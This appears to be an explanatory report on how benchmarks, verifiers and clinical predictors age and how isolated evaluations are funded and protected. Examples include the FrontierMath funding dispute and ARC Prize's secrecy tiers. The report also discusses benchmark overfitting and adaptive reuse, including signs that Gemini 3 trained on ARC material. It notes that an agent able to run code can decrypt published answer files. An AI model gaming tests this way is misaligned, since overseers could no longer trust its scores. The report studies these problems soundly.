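| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 20% | 0.4 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 17% | 2.4 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 24% | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 23% | 4.5 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 22% | 2.5 |

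These figures are rough. The web search returned a wrong answer about one time in ten, which can make a correct key look outdated. The BoolQ figures also conflict. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 78% of BoolQ's changeable questions. If 64% of the keys were out of date, at least 42% of its answers must have been current but marked wrong, yet the reported figure is 17%. The language model that compared the answers was probably inconsistent.

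The loss is small on most of these benchmarks, but it is largest for the models with the most current knowledge. On TruthfulQA, outdated answer keys lower GPT-4o-mini's score by about 4.5 points and the older Llama-3-8B's by about 1.6, which reduces GPT-4o-mini's lead by roughly three points. These figures leave out any points models gain when their outdated answers match an outdated key.

BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and an outdated passage can hide the fact that the answer key is outdated too. Without the passages, the model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the key. With the passages, it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts, probably because many of the passages were as outdated as the key.

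### Software and web tests whose surroundings change

A programming test depends on outside software as well as on its own questions. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, each with a reference solution and tests. People and language models reviewed the tasks before release, but users soon reported dozens of faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 tasks needed repair. In 12 of them, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package, an online service or a web page. The other common faults were tests that didn't match the instructions and time or memory limits that were too tight.

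Inexpensive language models often disagreed about which tasks had broken because of outside changes. Rerunning the reference solution is more reliable, because if a solution that used to pass now fails, something around it has changed. But this misses changes that break other correct solutions but not the reference.

Collections of past software bugs also age. *On the Reproducibility of Quantum Software Defect Datasets* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 62.6% of the stored bugs in ordinary software failed to reproduce at least once over time. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025) identifies missing dependencies, the outside packages a program needs, as the main cause and recommends storing copies of those packages. The copies keep the test running, but the test then measures how well an agent handles old software.

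Live websites are harder to preserve. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 set of tasks for real websites. They found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Saved copies of the sites avoid this problem, but they limit an agent to the saved pages.

*WebFovea* (2026) reports that in 13 of 100 tasks on live sites, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. Global warming potential, for example, can be calculated over either 20 or 100 years. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot with each answer. A reviewer could then tell whether the fact had changed or the answer had been wrong from the start.

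### Predictors that still rank people correctly

Predictive models also age after their developers stop updating them, and AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, can fail to detect this. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random person who has the condition than to a random person who doesn't. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so it stays the same even if every predicted risk is twice as high as it should be.

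*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a model of severe tooth loss that researchers fitted to 2016 survey data and then applied, unchanged, to later surveys. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850. But actual cases had fallen from about 101% of the predicted number to 79%, so the model was predicting 27% too many. A health service that used it to plan dental care would have noticed the overprediction much sooner than the drop in AUROC.

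*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model fitted to emergency-department records from 2016 and 2017 on records from 2018–2023. The model ranked patients slightly better in the later records than in its training data, with an AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.860, but its average error in the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 makes the model look more accurate than it was, since it comes from the data used to fit it, but an error of seven beds matters to a hospital regardless of the starting figure. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. Retraining twice a year raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining four times a year brought no further gain.

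### A frozen verifier when the truth moves

Suppose a verifier scores estimates of some quantity by how close they are to a stored value of 1.0, which is exactly right at the start. The true value then rises by 0.05 a round, so after 20 rounds it is 2.0 and the verifier's error is 1.0, although the verifier has not changed. If its operators had updated the stored value every five rounds, the error would never have exceeded 0.25. The error also grows this large because the true value always moves in the same direction. If it had gone up or down by 0.05 at random each round, the steps would have partly cancelled, and the typical error after 20 rounds would have been about 0.22.

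After 20 rounds, an acceptance gate that uses this verifier still correctly ranks an estimate of 0.6 above one of 0.3. But if the current version estimates 1.2 and a proposed version estimates 1.8, the gate rejects the proposal, even though 1.8 is much closer to the truth. The verifier ranks any two estimates between 1.0 and 2.0 in the wrong order. An aged check can therefore still catch crude failures while blocking the improvements that an advanced system needs.

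A system trained on the outputs that this verifier accepts would settle near 1.0 and score almost perfectly. When the verifier is a learned judge, training can also move the system's outputs away from the data the judge was trained on, even if the correct answers don't change. Updating the verifier with new data works only if the system hasn't influenced that data.

### When a successful warning looks false

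Liley and colleagues give influenza as an example. A risk assessment leads to widespread vaccination, and few people fall ill. The next year's assessment, fitted to the new records, suggests that vaccination is no longer necessary.

A hospital's risk score can also change the outcomes it is checked against. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 50% risk of emergency admission without treatment and a 10% risk with it. The score correctly puts their untreated risk at 50%, doctors treat all of them, and 100 are admitted instead of 500. Compared with the admission records, the score seems to have predicted five times too many admissions. A new score fitted to these records puts the risk of such patients at 10%. If doctors trust it and stop the treatment, 500 of the next 1,000 such patients are admitted.

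The effect of repeated updates depends on how strongly doctors respond to the score. The table compares two responses, using risks of 50% and 10% from a similar example by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues. Doctors who respond strongly treat all patients with a score of 50%, half of those at 30% and none at 10%. Doctors who respond mildly treat five-sixths of patients at 50%, half at 30% and one-sixth at 10%. Each update fits the score to only the latest records.

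| | Score if doctors respond strongly | Score if doctors respond mildly |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 50% | 50% |
| First update | 10% | 17% |
| Second update | 50% | 39% |
| Third update | 10% | 24% |
| Fourth update | 50% | 34% |
| In the long run | Alternates between 50% and 10% | 30% |

The steady score of 30% is more troubling than the alternating one. Doctors treat half the patients and 30% of all the patients are admitted, so the score would pass any test of accuracy on current data. But it indicates that these patients are at moderate risk, when half of them would be admitted without treatment. Among 1,000 such patients, 300 are admitted each period, and treating all 1,000 would reduce this to 100.

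Liley and colleagues also prove that a better method of fitting scores can appear to perform worse. Suppose one score selects 1,000 people whose average risk of admission without treatment is 30%, a better score selects 1,000 whose average risk is 50%, and treating the people selected prevents four-fifths of admissions. The weaker score predicts 300 admissions and 60 occur, an error of 240. The better score predicts 500 and 100 occur, an error of 400. Managers who compared these errors might keep the weaker score.

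Complete records of who received treatment, and why, would let statisticians correct for its effect. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that this is usually possible, because a score influences doctors' decisions in ways that nobody writes down. They also warn against relying on patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors may have had good reasons not to treat those patients, who therefore don't represent the rest.

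### How many patients should go without the score

Developers can avoid the problem by fitting the next version to a randomly chosen holdout of patients who are not given a score. The holdout should be no larger than necessary, because its patients lose the benefit of the current score, but if it is too small, the next version will be inaccurate for everyone else.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of a holdout of n patients as

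k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the total number of patients, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was fitted to n held-out cases. The cost can be money, deaths or cases of a disease.

In a simple case, k₂(n) equals c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfect score and a/n is the extra cost of inaccuracy, which shrinks as the holdout grows. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the best size,

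n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)).

The best holdout size therefore grows with the square root of the population. If the number of patients quadruples, the holdout should only double, so each patient's chance of being in it is halved.

If there are 400,000 patients, k₁ − c is 0.003 cases of disease per patient, and a is 0.75, the best size is 10,000.

| Holdout size | Extra cases among patients without the score | Extra cases from an inaccurate score | Total |
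|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.5 | 120 | 127.5 |
| 5,000 | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 17,500 | 52.5 | 17 | 69.5 |
| 40,000 | 120 | 7.5 | 127.5 |

A holdout that is 7,500 patients too small adds 67.5 cases to the minimum, while one that is 7,500 too large adds fewer than ten. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a larger holdout when the best size is uncertain.

They applied their method to the pre-eclampsia score, assuming 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years. One estimate of the curve relating expected cases to holdout size put the best holdout at 10,271 out of 400,000 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A more flexible estimate put it at 13,313. These holdout sizes differ by almost a third, but the expected number of cases over five years was nearly the same, 8,172 and 8,164, because the curve is flat near its lowest point.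 Their figures imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among the women without the score. These are planning estimates, not results from a real holdout, and the researchers simulated part of the data because they had no access to the original records.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to have a holdout can be less ethical than having one, since it exposes the whole population to a worse score. Their argument is easier to accept for tooth decay than for a disease that kills quickly, because patients in the holdout stand to lose less. If nobody may go without the score, k₁ is effectively infinite and the best holdout is empty.

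A holdout can also become contaminated. Doctors who use the score every day may learn which features raise it and use that knowledge on patients who have no score. In the earlier example, if doctors treat a quarter of the high-risk patients in the holdout for this reason, the recorded risk falls from 50% to 40%, and the next score will be too low for everyone. Hospitals can reduce this by assigning each doctor only to patients with scores or only to patients without them, although doctors who have already used the score will still remember what they learned from it.

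### Fraudulent payments and recommended videos

The problem is stark for payment companies. Stripe, which processes card payments for other businesses, has a model that predicts whether a payment will be charged back for fraud, according to a talk transcribed by InfoQ. If Stripe blocks the payment, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. To address this, Stripe added some randomness to its decisions in production, according to Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*.

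Suppose the model would block 1,000 payments, and the company lets a random 5% of them, or 50, through. If 30 of those 50 turn out to be fraudulent, about 600 of the 1,000 probably were, and the model would have blocked about 400 legitimate payments. The estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the company has to let 30 frauds through to get it, but it couldn't get this estimate from its ordinary records. To train the next model, engineers can count each payment let through as 20, so that it also represents 19 that were blocked.

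Recommendation services usually compare two versions of a recommender by giving each to a different group of users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains how the groups contaminate each other. If a new recommender shows its users more recent posts, those users generate data about recent posts. The service also trains the old recommender on this data, so the control group starts to see more recent posts too. Users can also influence one another directly, for example when a friend in the other group likes a post.

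*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with this weakness. The platform applied an intervention to only 10% of its users and updated its models in batches, which limited contamination of the control group but didn't eliminate it. The measured difference between the groups therefore probably understates the intervention's effect. If an intervention raised some measure by 5 points and the control group picked up a tenth of that effect, the measured difference would be 4.5 points.

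Training each recommender only on its own group's data would keep the groups apart but leave each recommender with less to learn from. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes training on both groups' data and weighting each record by how likely it was to come from one group or the other. This works only as well as the model that estimates those probabilities.

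### Updates that look better and do worse

A new version of a system can also change how other people and programs behave. A driving program that cuts into small gaps may do well in a test where the surrounding cars keep to their recorded paths, but on a real road the other drivers respond. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, call the agreement between tested and real gains "improvement fidelity". They compare

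- the verifier's score for the new version minus its score for the old one, and
- the new version's performance in a world that has responded to it, minus the old version's performance in a world that has responded to the old one.

Because the errors in two scores can add up, a verifier that scores every version to within two points can still mistake a real loss of just under four points for a gain. Good average accuracy gives even less protection. Suppose a verifier scores 101 versions perfectly, except that it swaps the scores of two neighbours. Its average error is tiny, but if an agent keeps proposing to replace the better of those two with the worse, the verifier is wrong every time.

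Wang and colleagues simulated 90 decisions, 30 in each of two simple poker games (Leduc and Kuhn) and 30 in Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games. Each decision offered a fixed set of updates and the option of keeping the current version. In 51 cases, none of the verifier's top-rated options was among the best after deployment. The updates rated best in those cases were not necessarily harmful, since an update can be an improvement without being the best option.

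A separate experiment with Leduc poker measured harm directly. Of the updates that the verifier rated as improvements, an average of 2.5% made the player worse when opponents had one step to respond, and 51.7% did when opponents had eight. A short trial would have missed nearly all of the damage. This failure can happen even when the verifier is external, unaltered and hasn't leaked, because it measures performance in a world that the update is about to change.

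More realistic tests would help, but they take a lot of resources. PIVOT-KG, a method from Wang and colleagues, reserves a limited number of them for the updates where a result is most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four realistic tests, its choices fell short of the best option by 0.0055 on average, compared with 0.0435 when the tests were assigned at random. It also did clearly better in Leduc poker but made little difference in Kuhn poker. Results for Melting Pot and two earlier driving experiments were inconclusive. All of these experiments used simulators, where researchers can replay the same situation with both versions. Operators of a real service can't do that, and their customers or competitors may take months to adapt.

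### Refreshing a check breaks the record

In the example of the moving truth, suppose the operators correct the verifier after 20 rounds by replacing 1.0 with 2.0. A system that still estimates 1.0 then goes from a perfect score to an error of 1.0, although it hasn't changed. Refreshing a check makes its scores accurate again, but people can no longer compare them directly with earlier ones.

WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites, has been updated by different papers without coordination. *RMSWeb* (2026) drops 55 tasks as outdated beyond repair, leaving 588. *Back to Basics* (2026) keeps 536, and moves the dates in 64 travel tasks forward by three years. An agent that solved the same 500 tasks in all three versions would score 78% on the original set, 85% on the *RMSWeb* version and 93% on the *Back to Basics* version. *Back to Basics* warns readers not to compare its scores with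 those for the full set.

*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) questions whether some of the changes were necessary. According to its review, the company Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible when many were only difficult. *RMSWeb* based its selection on Browser Use's. Another company, Skyvern, made some tasks easier. In a task to find a cookie recipe, it lowered the required rating from five stars to 4.5.

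*Emergence WebVoyager* recommends deleting any task that no longer works and recalculating all earlier scores without it. This takes little work if the earlier teams kept a result for every task. It doesn't work for tasks that somebody has repaired or replaced, because the old systems would have to attempt the new versions, and the owners of those systems may have withdrawn them. Xue and colleagues promise to replace outdated tasks with others of similar difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs. But two tasks that each take a person eight steps may not be equally hard for an agent.

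*RMSWeb* ran all its models within the same period, so its comparisons between them are fair, but next year's models will face different websites. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a policy of publishing every change as a new version and archiving the old ones. This lets readers see which tasks produced an old score, but it doesn't preserve the websites as they were.

Buchanan and colleagues measured how much repairing a benchmark changes its results by running 19 agents on both the old and the repaired versions of Terminal-Bench. The agents' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). On average, the new score was 2.1 points plus 1.04 times the old one, so an old score of 60% corresponds to about 64.5%. This conversion is unreliable for individual agents. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored over seven points more than the formula predicts and rose three places,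 while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. The repairs did more than correct for ageing, since five tasks whose tests had wrongly rejected valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks.

The conflict is less serious for an acceptance gate than for a public ranking, because a gate only compares a proposed version with the current one. Its operators can run both on fresh tasks each time, as in Lu's paired evaluation, and do not need to keep the old scores.

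Measuring progress over several years is harder. Operators can run the old and new checks on the same systems at each changeover and convert the scores, but the conversion errors accumulate. If each conversion has a typical error of two points and the errors are independent, a comparison across nine changeovers has a typical error of six points.

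## What it costs to keep a check isolated

Isolating a check takes money, expert labour and cooperation from companies that would often benefit from seeing the questions. In practice, the operators of a test need

- question writers from outside the development team;
- storage and computers that neither the system nor its developers can reach;
- a limit on what each result reveals;
- a count of how often developers have used the test;
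- people to find and repair faulty questions;
- new questions to replace those that have leaked or become too easy.

The best-documented costs come from public benchmarks for language models.

### Paying experts to write questions

Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the 2,500 public questions in the test presented in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 per public question, but most accepted questions won no money, and the organisers offered their writers co-authorship of the paper instead.

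Reviewing took more labour. The organisers first gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. They logged over 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the roughly 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, so that round alone required at least 13,000 reviews.

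Filtering out the questions that models can answer also raises the share of faulty ones, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 27% of the questions sent to reviewers. Tests of professional work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, also need experts to mark the answers, because the answers are documents that a simple key can't score.

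The research organisation Epoch AI paid writers per problem for FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. A reader commenting on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited job advertisements offering $300 to $1,000 per problem and $200,000 a year for a project lead. The reader estimated the total cost at $400,000 to $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems. The original set had 300, so the true cost was probably lower.

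### A budget for one year

Suppose developers want to test ten versions of a system in a year, with at most a 5% risk that any score is more than five points from the truth. The operators pay $500 per problem and replace all the problems every year. The sample-size formulas for reused test sets then give these costs:

| What the developers learn during the year | Problems needed | Cost of writing them |
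|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the last test is over | 1,200 | $600,000 |
| Whether each version passed | 2,100 | $1.05 million |
| Everything, with a fresh set for each test | 12,000 | $6 million |

The cheapest option also needs a project lead and repairs. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12 in a June 2026 overhaul. At the same rates, the operators would have to repair about 460 problems and replace about 40. If each repair costs $100, the yearly total would be about $870,000, excluding the cost of reviewers, secure computers and running the models.

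Replacing the problems every two years would save almost half the writing cost. Testing 20 versions takes only about 1,340 problems if nobody sees a result, but developers would have to wait two years for their scores. Most of the expense in the table comes from giving developers feedback while they work.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It had asked the mathematicians who wrote the problems to sign confidentiality agreements and to avoid email and online editors when working on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. In Epoch AI's tests, models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). A new version of the FrontierMath paper, also released on December 20, acknowledged OpenAI's support, which Epoch AI had not mentioned publicly before.

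In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians contributing to FrontierMath had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

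The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. It let Epoch AI tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI admitted that it had not done this systematically.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied on LessWrong that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used them to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not check either statement. Several commenters pointed out that a company that promised not to train on the problems could still score many experimental versions on them and keep the best, which is adaptive reuse. OpenAI's competitors did not have the same opportunity. None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was legitimate. But he added that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until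 the holdout, then in development, was ready.

A holdout of 50 problems can reveal only large inflation in a score. A score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish 25% from 2% but too wide to detect inflation of five or ten points.

After the criticism, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they started work. Its benchmark pages now state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and still has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also discloses that xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4, under terms that let Epoch AI publish any result.

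Epoch AI has also accepted less precise results to protect the problems. For data security, it ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers instead of DeepSeek's own. Those outside servers failed so often that Epoch AI tested the model on 100 randomly chosen problems instead of the usual 290, which made the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide.

### Three levels of secrecy

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests, in which a system must work out the rule behind a few example puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how ARC-AGI-2 groups its tasks by how secret they are kept.

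| Tasks | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Practice and training |
| Semi-private (120) | Companies whose models receive them during a test | Scores for commercial models, and the live contest leaderboard |
| Private (120) | A few trusted people | Final contest scores |

ARC Prize tested the tasks on more than 400 people to make the sets equally difficult. Contestants see their semi-private scores during the contest, but ARC Prize reports the private scores only once, after the contest closes.

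A commercial model runs on its owner's servers, so testing it means sending the owner the questions. The private set avoids this by allowing only self-contained programs, which excludes many of the strongest systems. In 2025 the best contest entry scored 24% on the private set, while a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2.

For its semi-private set, ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain any data, and it does not let models search the web. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model, so it protected its questions but got no score for the model. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reports that after complaints from business customers, Anthropic said in September that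 a new system would eventually let it monitor misuse without keeping their data.

ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. To verify a submission on ARC-AGI-2, it requires the two scores to agree to within three points. That is a strict limit for 120 tasks, since chance typically moves a score near 50% by four or five points, though closely matched sets would vary less. The comparison can still miss a system that has learned the general style of the puzzles, because this raises both scores.

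Chollet and colleagues found signs that Gemini 3 had overfitted to ARC. They gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is ARC's own colour code. The model had almost certainly trained on ARC material, though possibly only the public tasks. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised the score. The Decoder raises a similar possibility about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 made smaller gains and roughly tied with two other models.

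Even a well-protected test can become too easy. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026. The winning programs are open source and run offline, so the rise isn't evidence of a leak. But the set can no longer measure much further progress, so the money and labour spent protecting it have to be spent again on a new one. ARC Prize releases a new version roughly once a year.

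Running the tests costs money too. ARC Prize's policy limits an evaluation to $10,000, but *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports a cost of $26,000 for one result. People who submit their own systems may have to pay part of the cost, since ARC Prize reimburses at most $2,500 for each new verified high score.

### Fresh questions instead of secret ones

A test can avoid some of the burden of secrecy by using questions that did not exist when the model was trained. LiveCodeBench records the date of each programming problem, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. LiveBench and SWE-rebench also add new questions over time. These tests can reuse existing material, such as contest problems or software repairs, which is much cheaper than commissioning questions from experts.

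Models are least likely to have trained on the newest questions, but there are fewer of them. If a benchmark gains 30 suitable problems a month and testers evaluate a model two months after its training data ends, they have 60 problems and a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Waiting longer gives them more problems, but the next model may train on those. A new question can also closely resemble an old one. Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing hidden questions in rotation and deciding in advance when to retire a test.

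FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, has no answer key to protect. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one, and the proof checker Lean verifies the result. The drawback is that the problems can run out, because each one loses most of its value as a test once somebody publishes a proof.

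### Secrecy and outside audit

Outsiders can't correct questions they can't see. *Humanity's Last Exam* published its main questions in early 2025, and by July outside reviewers had reported that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath's problems secret and did not release its major correction until 19 months after announcing the test. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Publishing the problems might have exposed these errors sooner, although few people could have checked such difficult problems, and earlier AI systems might have missed the errors.

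Such errors can distort comparisons between models. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had rejected correct answers to one of FrontierMath's 48 hardest private problems. Five OpenAI model versions had solved it, and correcting the error raised each one's score by about two points.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would report

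- how people reviewed the questions and what they removed;
- what the tests require without saying so;
- what the operators did to limit leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on any cleaner part of the test.

Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal tests. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but published nothing about how it chose or checked the tasks. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task when it audited public programming benchmarks.

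Most of this trail would be safe to publish even for a hidden test, since the number of questions removed doesn't reveal any answers. Listing the tests' unstated requirements is riskier because it could tell developers exactly what to write. An outside auditor could check those requirements in confidence, and the operators could publish them when they retire the questions. The trail should also include how many versions developers have scored and what they learned each time. Without this information, readers can't judge how much adaptive reuse may have inflated a score.

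*Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 public questions that anyone can inspect and a private set that helps the organisers detect models that have overfitted to the public ones. The private questions still depend on the organisers' own checks.

### Trusted parties and technical barriers

An independent organisation can hold the questions, but it usually needs money and access from the companies it tests. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies. It names its donors, gives them no access to hidden tasks, and keeps staff with a personal interest in a company out of decisions about that company's results. An academic panel reviews its methods, but not each result. These rules are stronger than those in the original FrontierMath arrangement, in which the funder owned the problems.

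Secure computing could reduce the need for trust. The testers would load their encrypted questions, and the company would load its encrypted model, into a sealed part of a processor that neither side can inspect. Only the score would come out. Both sides would still have to trust the processor's maker and the program that calculates the score. For commercial models, ARC Prize relies on contracts instead, and the Fable 5 case shows that such an arrangement can end when a company changes its policy.

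Encrypting a published answer file keeps readable answers away from programs that collect web pages for training. It gives little protection if the key is also public, because a person, or an agent that can download files and run code, can then decrypt the file.

Some benchmark authors put a unique string of random text, called a marker, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers search for the marker and every copy retains it. Anyone who rewords a question or pastes it into a forum will probably leave the marker out. Spiesberger and colleagues found that such unmarked copies can be common in training data. A model that can recite a marker has probably been trained on text containing it, but a model that can't may still have been trained on the questions.

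### Who pays, and who gains from a lapse

Isolation often burdens people who get little in return. Many specialists contributed questions to *Humanity's Last Exam* without winning a prize, and the FrontierMath mathematicians followed strict secrecy rules without knowing that OpenAI would receive their solutions. Test operators pay for repairs that get no publicity. Customers may have to choose a model without an independent score to guide them, and in medicine, patients in a holdout group go without the benefit of a risk score.

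Developers have the clearest reason to let isolation lapse. Access to a test gives them a target for their work and perhaps a better score to announce. Isolation also slows them down when they have to wait for results or receive only a pass or fail. Test operators have reason to be lenient too, because they can lose funding or early access to a new model if their rules are strict. Even companies with no interest in the test questions may want to keep prompts to detect misuse, as Anthropic did.

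Inside a company, the team whose version is being judged may also control the test server and its budget. Managers can reduce this conflict of interest by putting the test under a separate team that has the authority to refuse requests for more detailed results and whose funding doesn't depend on the scores.
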